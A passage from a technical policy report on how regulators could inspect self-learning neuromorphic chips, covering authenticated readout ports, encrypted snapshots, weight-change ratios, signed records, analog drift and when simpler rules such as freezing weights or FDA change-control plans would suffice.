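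The second half is weaker, because making a port read-only does not prevent theft or protect privacy. A wiretap is also read-only, and the harm comes from who obtains the copied conversation. Stolen weights can also help an attacker find inputs that deceive the device, so reading one unit can lead to active attacks on others that share its factory model.

A port is safer than a wiretap system if it works only through a physical connection, on one device at a time, and in a way the owner will notice, because a spy would then have to visit every device. A rule that only requires the port to be read-only would not guarantee any of these design choices. If inspectors could read any robot over the internet, the port would have much the same weakness as the wiretap system.

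Nvidia's condition of knowledge and consent is harder to satisfy. A port that the owner uses voluntarily, to diagnose a fault or save a backup, clearly meets it. But after a serious accident, investigators may need to read a chip against the wishes of its owner or manufacturer. European law already accepts something similar for crash recorders, but those hold only a few seconds of driving data. A household robot's weights may reflect months of somebody's private life.

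## Can the state be opened to inspectors and closed to everyone else?

To a large extent, it can. A chip can keep its port shut until it receives a signed request, encrypt what it exports, or publish a summary in place of its weights. A thief would gain much less from any of these than from an open port. But every method still requires trust, because somebody has to hold the keys and the inspector has to rely on the firmware that produced the record. Analog chips add a further problem. The standard way to check that a record is genuine is an exact hash, and a second reading of the same analog array usually won't match it.

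The table applies four standard security techniques to self-learning chips. Its entries are inferences, not results from tested products.

| Arrangement | What the inspector learns | What a thief could gain | Who has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port that opens only to a signed request | The part of the state that the request names | Nothing through the closed port; that part of the state with a stolen signing key and the device | Holder of the signing key; whoever runs the inspector's computer |
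| Export encrypted to the inspector's key | The same | Size and timing of the files; their contents with a stolen decryption key | Holder of the decryption key |
| Inspection on site, with no copy leaving | Results of agreed tests | Little, unless the test machine leaks | Whoever built and checked the test machine |
| Summary in place of weights | Roughly how much the chip learned, and when | Hints about the user's habits | Whoever wrote the firmware that computes the summary |

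### A port that checks who is asking

With authenticated access, the chip holds the inspector's public key and uses it to check each request:

1. The inspector's equipment asks for access, and the chip replies with a random number that it has not used before.
2. The inspector signs a request containing that number, the chip's serial number and the part of the state to read.
3. The chip checks the signature. If it is valid, the chip opens the port for that part of the state only and notes the visit in its log.

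The random number stops a thief from recording one request and replaying it later. The serial number limits permission to a single robot, so it doesn't open every robot of the same model.

The extra circuits are small. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which AI chips check signed operating licences. The signature check takes about 40,000 transistors and the random number generator about 70. Storing the weights of the small ReckOn chip in standard six-transistor memory cells would take about 6.3 million transistors. A similar signature check would add about 0.6% to that count.

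A request could also need two signatures, perhaps from a regulator and a court, so that one stolen key would not be enough. Ansari rates a related idea, requiring several parties to approve a large training run, as speculative. A signatory might not respond, and a manufacturer might prefer not to after an accident, so a rule could let any two of three parties open the port.

### Exporting a file that only the inspector can read

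Authentication controls who can open the port, but the weights still leave the chip in readable form. Encrypted export protects them in transit. The chip encrypts the snapshot with a fresh random key, encrypts that key with the inspector's public key, and sends both. Only the holder of the matching private key can recover the weights. A manufacturer could store a year of snapshots from a household robot without being able to read them.

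If the robot exports only the weights that have changed, the size of each file can still reveal how much the robot learned that day. The manufacturer could pad every file to the same length, but that would give up the savings from sending only the changes.

Owners can't read the encrypted file that leaves their home, so a dishonest manufacturer could hide sound recordings in it. An independent laboratory could check for this by buying an ordinary unit, loading its own key and decrypting the file, if the manufacturer allows test keys.

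### Inspection without taking a copy

Inspectors can also be limited to taking away only their results. Shavit suggests that they either visit the data centre or have the owner remove sensitive parts, such as storage, and send the chip to a neutral site. On a self-learning device, the storage may hold the snapshots and logs that inspectors need, so the two sides would first have to agree on which parts to leave in and which tests to run.

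In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a version for rival states, which includes a jointly verified data centre that runs computations without exposing the confidential data they use. They believe serious effort could make rules on data-centre AI verifiable within a few years. They are far less hopeful about mobile devices in sensitive uses such as weapons, where proving compliance can require a state to expose secrets. A self-learning chip in a military drone would have this problem.

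For a household robot, a manufacturer and a regulator could share a much simpler test machine. It would run a snapshot and report, for example, how often the robot fails to stop for a child. This works if the chip is digital, but an inspector would have to test an analog chip itself. The manufacturer and regulator would also need to limit the number of tests, because someone who collected enough answers could use them to train an imitation.

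Staff time is another limit. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 data-centre chips a year. At that rate, checking 1% of a million household robots each year would take ten inspectors, not counting the time needed to collect the robots or run behavioural tests.

### The weight-change ratio

A summary exposes the least. The best-defined example is the weight-change ratio that Kashif and colleagues propose, which is the number of synapses modified in a period divided by the total number of synapses. A thief who read a log of this ratio would not get the weights, but if the log came from a robot that learns faces, a jump in the ratio might reveal when a new person moved in.

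The ratio depends on a flag that goes up whenever a learning rule updates a synapse. Kashif and colleagues give no example of a chip with such a flag, and it is hard to find one. They cite *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) in support of the ratio, but its general measures of an algorithm cover accuracy, memory, sparsity, the number of synaptic operations and how often the model runs, not the number of weight changes.

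In every learning phase, Loihi 2's learning engine reads every synapse that can learn. In the object-recognition experiment, it swept all 384,000 synapses for each frame, although at most one prototype was due to change. A flag raised whenever the engine processed a synapse would therefore give a ratio of 1 for every frame. To flag only actual changes, the engine would have to compare each synapse's old weight with its new one, and Hajizada and colleagues describe no such signal. They do recommend that future engines skip synapses that have no update due, which would save time and make the flag easier to add.

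The TEXEL research chip comes closest. According to Greatorex and colleagues, once memristors are fitted to the chip, one of its digital pins can show the pulse that writes to a synapse's memristors. But the pin follows only one selected synapse, and the chip has 9,720 synapses that learn.

*Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) reports that the BrainScaleS-2 processor that runs the learning rule can also read the weights efficiently. A program on that processor could therefore compare each new weight with the old one and keep a total of the changes, but the inspector would have to trust the program.

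Other designs have a signal that controls learning more broadly. In *Syn2Logic* (2026), a "learn" signal arrives with the input and switches learning on, and its effect fades with a time constant of 2 milliseconds. *Neuromorphic analog circuits for robust on-chip always-on learning in spiking neural networks* (2023) describes circuits that generate a "stop-learning" signal. A log of these signals would take little space and would show when a chip could learn, but it would not show whether any weight changed.

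### Fifty changes among a million

Even with a perfect flag, the ratio would be hard to interpret. Suppose that a chip has a million synapses and that 50 of them change in a day. The ratio is

50 / 1,000,000 = 0.00005,

which suggests a nearly frozen model. If the changes are tiny and scattered across the network, that is probably right. But suppose that the last layer has 50 inputs for each category the chip can recognise. Fifty changes are then exactly enough to add a category, such as a new face that unlocks the front door.

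Yik and colleagues tested networks already trained to recognise 100 spoken words. The networks then learned ten more words at a time, from five recordings of each, by replacing only the parameters of the last layer. The better network recognised the added words with an average accuracy of 79.6%.

The ratio also depends on the size of the network. In the Loihi 2 experiment, learning one new prototype changes up to 1,280 of 384,000 weights, or 0.33%. On a chip filled to Loihi 2's limit of 120 million synapses, learning the same prototype would change about 0.001%. An alarm threshold set for the smaller network would miss that change on the larger one.

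Reporting where the changes fall would help, because 50 changes on one neuron mean something quite different from one change on each of 50 neurons. If the million synapses belong to 20,000 neurons with 50 inputs each, a six-bit counter for every neuron would take 15 kilobytes, compared with 125 kilobytes for one bit per synapse.

Some important changes raise no flag. Every weight on an analog chip can drift while the ratio stays at zero, because no learning rule has acted. On TEXEL, each weight also moves towards one of its two end points between learning events. In the Loihi 2 experiment, someone could change the chip's answers without altering any synapse by swapping two category names in the table on the host computer.

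Kashif and colleagues hope that a sudden rise in the ratio would expose tampering. But an attacker who wrote new weights through a test port would bypass the learning rule, so the change would not trigger the flag. To catch this, a designer would have to attach the flag to the circuit that writes to the memory.

### Signing the record

The inspector needs to know that any record the chip exports is genuine. The chip can sign a hash of the record with its private key, as with the signed measurements described earlier, which ties the record to that chip and lets the inspector detect any later change.

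An owner could still cheat with genuine records by handing over last year's snapshot or leaving out a week they want to hide. The signed part of each record should therefore include the chip's serial number, its firmware version, a running count and the hash of the previous record. If a record is removed from the middle, the hash in the next one won't match the record now before it. To detect missing records at the end, the inspector can send a fresh random number and have the chip sign it together with the current count. If the count is 365 and the owner has supplied only the first 300 records, the last 65 are missing.

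In one version of Shavit's snapshot scheme, the chip cannot resume work until a trusted server acknowledges its signed hash. This would be impractical for a medical sensor or a moving robot, which can't stop whenever it loses its connection. A protected counter on the chip suits such devices better.

### Why exact hashes fail on analog chips

If a digital chip has learned nothing since it signed a record, a new reading of its weights will give the same hash. On an analog chip, it almost certainly won't. Suppose that an array has a million devices and that each has an independent 1% chance of giving a different number the second time. The chance that all of them agree is

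0.99^1,000,000 ≈ 10^−4365.

About 10,000 readings would differ, and a single difference changes the whole hash. Even if each device had a one-in-a-million chance of reading differently, the hashes would match only 37% of the time.

Chips that store one bit per device can avoid this. Singh and colleagues measured memristor resistances of 1.55 to 1.67 kilohms in one state and 31 to 155 kilohms in the other. A threshold at 7 kilohms is more than a factor of four from either range, so repeated readings should give the same bits and the same hash. But the hash would not reflect the fivefold spread within the high-resistance state. If the chip also used levels between the two states, as theirs can, much of this margin would disappear.

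### Checking a reading that never repeats exactly

The simplest solution is to hash a saved reading of the array rather than the array itself. The chip reads each device once, saves the results as an ordinary file, then immediately hashes and signs that file. An unedited file will always match its hash, so a match proves that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. It does not prove that the reading was accurate or that the array still holds those values.

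To check the array again later, the inspector can compare a new reading with the saved one and allow some tolerance. In the example above, noise alone makes about 10,000 readings differ, with a standard deviation of about 100. If somebody has altered 50 devices, the expected total rises by only about 50, which the inspector would not notice. The inspector should therefore also look at the size of each difference, because noise might move a reading by one level while a planted change might move it by ten.

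An attacker who knows the tolerance can stay within it. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 equally active inputs. If the attacker raises every weight by one level, the total rises by 1,000 levels. Random errors of one level would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 32 (the square root of 1,000). A good test therefore also looks for many small differences in the same direction on one neuron.

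Comparing readings means that somebody has to keep the old one, which a thief could steal. An error-tolerant commitment avoids this. Cryptographers designed such methods for secrets that never read the same way twice, such as fingerprints. They use an error-correcting code, which is a set of bit strings, called codewords, that differ so much from one another that a codeword with a few errors is still recognisable. One version works like this:

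1. The chip reads its array as a string of bits, picks a random codeword of the same length and stores the codeword's hash.
2. It also stores a list of the positions where the reading and the codeword differ. It then deletes the reading and the codeword.
3. At an inspection, the chip reads the array again and flips the bits at the listed positions. The result is the codeword, with an error wherever the new reading differs from the old one.
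4. The code corrects the errors, and the inspector checks that the corrected codeword has the stored hash.

In a toy example, the only codewords are 000 and 111. The chip reads 101 and picks 111, so the list contains only the middle position, where the two differ. A later reading gives 100. Flipping the middle bit gives 110, which is closer to 111 than to 000, and the hash matches. A real system needs far longer codewords, because anyone could guess between two codewords.

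The inspector learns only that the array is close to its earlier state. A thief would get the list, which reveals part of the reading. In the toy example, it shows that the middle bit differs from the other two. If 1% of a million bits can change between readings, the theoretical minimum size of the list is about 81,000 bits, and practical codes need more. Learned weights also follow patterns, so a thief might be able to guess some of the rest.

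The tolerance also hides small changes, because a commitment that accepts up to 10,300 differing bits to cover ordinary noise will usually accept 50 altered bits.

Drift eventually makes even a chip that nobody has tampered with fail these tests. Suppose its phase-change devices have 32 evenly spaced levels, numbered 0 to 31. The earlier drift example had an 11% loss for a tenfold increase in the time since the last write. That loss makes every level from 5 up read at least one level too low. If the chip uses all levels equally, 84% of the readings will have changed.

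With a log of write times, the controller can correct for the expected loss. But devices drift at different rates, so errors still build up and the chip has to make a new commitment from time to time. Each new commitment makes the array's current contents the reference, including any planted changes. Learning also changes the contents, so a comparison with an old reading is useful only if the chip has stopped learning or a log accounts for every update since.

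### Who holds the keys

A robot may stay in use for ten years, so a readout rule has to allow for people losing or leaking keys and for the sale of companies that hold them.

In Petrie's design, the public key is stored in the chip's permanent read-only memory, so an attacker can't replace it. But the manufacturer can't replace it either, so if the matching private key leaks, every chip already sold will keep accepting requests from anyone who has it. If the public key were in rewritable memory, the manufacturer could replace it, but an attacker might be able to as well. Ansari notes a similar limit for encryption methods built into hardware, where the only remedy is new hardware if cryptographers abandon a method.

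The inspector's decryption key is the most valuable target. If a million robots each export a daily snapshot encrypted to the same key, stealing that key would expose 365 million files from one year alone. Giving each robot its own key would limit the damage, as long as the inspector didn't keep all the keys in one place. The inspector could also split a key into five shares held by different officials, with any three shares enough to use it. No official could then open the archive alone, and it could still be opened if two shares were lost.

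Each chip's signing key needs protection too. Nvidia's H100 relies on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. If a manufacturer kept copies, it could sign false records that appear to come from any of its chips. This matters because the manufacturer may itself be under investigation after an accident. It would be safer for the chip to generate its own key pair and reveal only the public key.

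### False readings and physical tampering

A valid signature shows which chip signed a record, but not that the record is true. Firmware designed to deceive inspectors could store a copy of harmless weights and sign that copy, instead of the weights in use, whenever an inspector requested a snapshot.

Shavit points out two gaps in requiring chips to run only signed firmware. Until shortly before an inspection, an owner could keep using old firmware that lacks logging, and a manufacturer could conspire with the owner. To close the first gap, the chip could prove at an earlier date that it had installed the update. Ansari describes a proposal to address the second by using open-source designs for the security processor, which outsiders could examine. Outsiders would still have to confirm that the manufactured chip matched the published design.

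An inspector can also measure some weights directly, without going through the firmware. If 50 values in a million were false, the inspector would have to measure about 58,000 randomly chosen weights to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. On a digital chip, it may be quicker to feed the same unpredictable inputs to the chip and its exported copy. If the copy is complete, any difference between their answers means something is wrong. On an analog chip, ordinary mismatch could explain the difference.

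Physical tampering is the hardest problem to eliminate. Ansari argues that nobody can make tampering impossible, so hardware should make it evident, and Shavit's physical inspections are based on the same idea. But seals don't reveal every attack. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's secure enclave system, and some of their attacks ran entirely in software, leaving no physical trace.

Ansari also describes an enclosure that wipes a chip's secrets if somebody breaks in. On a self-learning chip, it would be better to wipe the signing key and leave the weights. The chip could no longer sign false records, and accident investigators would still have the weights as evidence, but a thief would have them too.

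## When is a requirement justified, and when would a simpler rule do?

A readout requirement is justified when a chip's learning could seriously injure someone and no simpler control would prevent the injury or let investigators explain it. Many products don't meet these conditions. Manufacturers can often use a simpler control, such as freezing the weights, agreeing on permitted changes in advance, resetting the chip regularly, testing its behaviour repeatedly or recording its inputs and outputs. European aviation guidance relies on freezing, and US medical-device guidance relies on changes agreed in advance.

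### Freezing the weights before sale

A manufacturer can develop a product on a learning chip and then switch learning off permanently before sale. This removes the risk that the product learns something harmful in use, and on a digital chip it makes tampering easy to detect. But it does not correct mistakes from the original training or stop analog weights from drifting.

The product also loses the ability to adapt. Hajizada and colleagues point out that fixed models become less accurate when the lighting, the background or the set of objects changes, and that periodic retraining off the device is generally too slow and uses too much power for small devices. A robot that often meets new kinds of packaging might therefore be less safe with frozen weights.

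A device's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. Large language models can adapt to examples placed in their input, so a device that stored such examples and reread them before each answer would in practice be learning. These models are too large for most small devices, but a rule on freezing should still cover stored examples as well as weights.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, issued in March 2024, covers only models that are "frozen" when the agency approves them and explicitly excludes online learning. The guidance is not binding, so it doesn't ban self-learning chips, but a company that wanted to fly one would have no agreed way to show that it was safe. EASA will initially accept even frozen models trained on labelled examples only in aircraft components outside the two most safety-critical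 classes. It also expects AI systems to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation, so a frozen model would still need a log.

Later work has not clearly changed this position. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. The terms of reference for that rulemaking, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on the March 2024 guidance. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

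EASA also published a draft update of the guidance on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. In the announcement, EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and more autonomous systems among the additions, but does not mention online learning. Reinforcement learning does not have to happen in service, because engineers can train a model in a simulator and then freeze it.

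### Agreeing on the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for future changes when they get approval for the device. Congress wrote these "predetermined change control plans" into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a description of each planned change, a protocol for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

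The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), applies to AI-enabled devices that the agency reviews through its three main routes to market. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is.

The 2024 text expressly includes "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically. The manufacturer should state how often changes will happen, and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. If each device adapts separately, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify a change. The FDA recommends keeping the changes few and specific, with each tied to a test whose pass mark is set in advance. It suggests that manufacturers define "guardrails"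 for automatic updates and encourages them to discuss such updates with the agency before applying.

Like Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, the FDA's plans let a regulator approve a range of future behaviour. Once approved, the plans have legal force. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and departing from the plan can lead to seizure of the devices or a court injunction. Kashif and colleagues, who expect on-chip learning to make certification obsolete, acknowledge that they explored sector-specific rules, such as US healthcare law, only to a limited extent.

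In both cases, it is hard to check that each device stays within that range. A manufacturer that sends the same update to every device can test it once before release, but a device that learns at a patient's bedside changes before anybody has tested the result. The protocol's four main parts cover data, retraining, performance tests and update procedures, so a manufacturer could plausibly comply using performance records alone.

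Where the limit sits in the product also matters. If a hearing aid has a fixed volume limiter after its learning circuit, the sound can't exceed the limit whatever the chip learns. Limits on individual weights are less reliable, because many small permitted changes can add up to a large change in behaviour. Kashif and colleagues suggest throttling any chip whose weight-change ratio passes a set threshold, which would control how much the chip learns but not what it learns. Any such limit also blocks improvements that the manufacturer didn't foresee.

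### Resetting to a tested state

A regular reset limits how long a harmful change can build up. If it takes three months of dismissed alarms to make a heart monitor ignore a dangerous rhythm, a monthly reset to the tested weights would prevent that change. A reset offers little protection against a mistake the chip learns from a single example, since the chip can make that mistake again the same day.

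The product also loses everything useful it has learned. Relearning takes little energy on a chip like Loihi 2, where 10,000 steps take 3.3 seconds and half a joule, not counting the network that prepares the input. Finding the examples again is harder, and so is finding the correct answers, which a host computer supplied in the experiment. A device that doesn't store its examples would have to wait until similar ones came up.

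Resets can also destroy evidence. If a robot injures someone on Monday and resets itself that night, investigators will find only the factory weights. A rule that requires resets should therefore also require the device to save its state first or cancel the reset after an accident. Analog chips can be restored to a tested state only approximately, so the manufacturer would need to test them again afterwards.

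### Repeated behavioural tests

Behavioural tests measure how a chip behaves, which is what an inspector most wants to know, and they work even on a chip with no readout port. If a chip passes all of n independent tests, the inspector can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 encounters therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. For frozen digital chips, one set of tests covers every unit. But if 1,000 robots have each learned different things, testing every robot to the same standard would take about 3 million tests, and the results would become less reliable as the robots kept learning.

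The tests have to include old skills, because learning something new can erase them. In the experiment by Hajizada and colleagues, one conventional network continued training as each of 40 object categories arrived. On average, its accuracy on a category fell 65 percentage points from its peak by the end of the experiment, compared with 13 points for the Loihi 2 system. Testing only the newest category would not have revealed either loss.

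The inspector should also switch learning off during the tests, or the chip may learn from them. Even then, tests can miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as a learned response to one person's face. Testing takes the device out of service for a while, but the owner keeps the benefits of learning.

### Recording inputs and outputs

An external recorder stores the chip's inputs and outputs. It needs no cooperation from the chip's maker and exposes no weights. Investigators could use the recording and an earlier snapshot to recompute what a digital chip had learned, but they could only approximate the state of an analog chip.

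The amount of data varies greatly between devices. A heart monitor that takes 250 two-byte readings a second produces about 43 megabytes a day. A hearing aid that samples sound 16,000 times a second, also at two bytes each, produces about 2.8 gigabytes a day. Its recorder would also capture every conversation near the wearer.

In some devices, snapshots are smaller and less intrusive than external recordings. A robot using the Loihi 2 object-recognition system at ten frames a second would produce 1.1 gigabytes a day even if it stored only the 1,280 one-byte numbers that describe each frame. Hourly copies of all 384,000 learned weights would take 9.2 megabytes a day, about 1/120 as much.

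### Four products

In a paper for a September aviation conference, EASA (2026) argues that the effort spent on assurance should match the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the AI. A software tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently checks all its output. The table applies similar reasoning to four imagined products. It is this report's own analysis, not a regulator's classification.

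| Product | Readout feature needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing aid that adapts to its wearer | None | A fixed volume limit and a reset button control the main risks, and recording would invade privacy |
| Heart monitor that learns a patient's rhythm | Daily snapshot and a log of learning | A harmful change could be gradual, unnoticed and fatal |
| Warehouse robot that only learns to recognise parcels | None | Mistakes mostly cost money, and a separate safety system stops the robot |
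| Warehouse robot whose learning affects how it moves near people | Hourly snapshot and an event log | Tests can't cover every situation, and snapshots are small |
| Large analog accelerator with frozen weights | None for learning | The operator has the original weight file and can test the chip for drift |
| Large analog accelerator that learns in use | Port for measurement on site, plus a log of writes | Errors could affect many users, and a copy alone would not reproduce the behaviour |

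The hearing aid could learn to treat a siren as background noise, a risk its wearer might not notice. An audiologist could test for this by playing warning sounds at a routine check, without seeing any weights. The FDA's plans apply only to devices that the agency reviews before sale, so a simple hearing aid that needs no review would not have one.

The heart monitor resembles one of the FDA's own examples, which Healthcare Dive describes as intensive-care software that combines heart signals, blood pressure and blood-oxygen readings. A manufacturer could set a minimum sensitivity that dismissed alarms can't lower, and have the monitor test itself every night on stored recordings of dangerous rhythms. With 300 recordings of ten seconds each, played at normal speed, the test would take 50 minutes. If the monitor caught all 300, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than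 1% of similar rhythms. The test would be less informative about a patient whose heart signals differ from the recordings, so a snapshot would still be valuable after a death. On a chip the size of ReckOn, a daily copy would take up 132 kilobytes, far less than the heart recording.

The heart monitor could do without a port if the manufacturer let only a few named settings adapt, such as the heart rate that triggers an alarm. The device could then record those settings in an ordinary log.

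Whether the requirement is justified for the warehouse robot depends on whether its safety system is separate from the learning chip. A laser scanner that cuts power to the motors when someone comes too close works regardless of what the robot has learned. If the learning chip decides whether an object is a person, it is part of the safety system, and the snapshot should then include the table of category names stored on the host computer.

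In principle, the case for requiring a port is strongest for the accelerator, because one chip could serve thousands of people and its operator could afford the extra circuits. But analog accelerators that learn in use are still mostly in the future, so for now a regulator could just ask operators to declare when they start using one.

### What a drafter has to decide

**The chip or the finished product.** A chip maker often doesn't know whether its chip will end up in a toy or a heart monitor. A device maker knows the use but can't add a port to a chip it has bought. The main requirement should therefore apply to the finished product, and the chip maker should have a smaller duty to publish which parts of the state the chip can export and how to decode them. EASA's aviation guidance suggests a level in between, the "AI/ML constituent", which it defines as the hardware and software that together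 perform one AI function, including the processing before and after the model. A requirement at that level would cover the table of category names as well as the chip.

A readout rule could apply when a product retains changes from use that could significantly affect its safety. This test is similar to the FDA's plans, which cover changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The label "neuromorphic" would be a poor trigger, and so would any change in stored parameters, because that would include analog chips that merely recalibrate themselves. Applying the safety test requires judgement, so the regulator would need to publish examples.

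**Research exemptions.** Laboratory chips such as TEXEL usually have more readout than a product would, and requiring certification for them would slow research without protecting the public. An exemption should depend on where the chip is used rather than who owns it, because a university that tests a self-learning robot on a hospital ward exposes patients to much the same risks as a company would.

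How often a product saves its state should depend on how quickly it can learn something dangerous and how long it keeps its inputs. If a digital device keeps its inputs for 24 hours and saves its full state at least once a day, investigators can start from the last snapshot and recompute everything up to the accident. If it saves its state only once a week, up to six days of learning may be missing. To investigate long-term changes, they also need a few older snapshots, perhaps one a month.

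Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer keeps the test records for each change in its own quality system. This is convenient, but the manufacturer may have reason to alter the records after an accident. To guard against this, it could keep the encrypted snapshots and send only their signed hashes to an independent body. For a household device, the snapshots could stay on the device until an accident or a repair.

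A compliance test should check that the exported state is complete and accurate, not just that the port produces a file. For a digital chip, a laboratory could load the exported state into a second chip, give both chips the same inputs with learning switched on, and require identical answers and final weights. This would expose an export that left out the learning traces. For an analog chip, the laboratory could change a known set of devices by known amounts and check that the port detected the changes within the manufacturer's declared accuracy.

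### Acting early or waiting for products

The case for early requirements is that nobody can add a port to a chip after it is sold. Kashif and colleagues want researchers and regulators to treat assurance as part of the design process, "not an afterthought", so that regulation doesn't lag behind the technology again. Early requirements could also be cheap where a design already has most of the readout circuits.

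Regulators are slow as well. The FDA published its first discussion paper on planned changes to medical AI in April 2019 and its final guidance more than five and a half years later, in December 2024. EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021 and took almost four more years to propose its first specifications. If a regulator starts work only once self-learning products are common, several generations of chips may be in use by the time it has a rule.

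The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which designs will succeed. A format written for today's prototype-based chips might be useless for memristor arrays, and a rule that specified the wrong precision could burden small companies without helping investigators. Kashif and colleagues note that researchers still report obstacles to scaling up neuromorphic chips and integrating them with conventional tools. Companies might also respond to a rule limited to on-chip learning by moving the learning to a charger or a remote server, where the rule would not cover the same risk.

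The two regulators' histories partly support both sides. Both acted early, but they began with discussion papers and guidance rather than requirements. EASA intends to revisit its limits on safety-critical uses once it has more experience, and the FDA describes automatic updates as "an evolving area". Neither has published a long record of devices that learn in service, so their caution shows how regulators handle uncertainty but doesn't show that their limits are correct.

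The argument for waiting is strongest for analog chips, where no standard method of readout exists. It is much weaker for digital chips in safety-critical products, since their makers can often export the weights already. A regulator could reasonably require snapshots from those products now, ask makers of analog chips to disclose what they can measure, and fund trials of analog readout before setting a standard. A company could then avoid the stricter duty by choosing an analog chip. To prevent that, the regulator could require makers of analog products with the same safety role to freeze the weights until they can show another way to control the risk.
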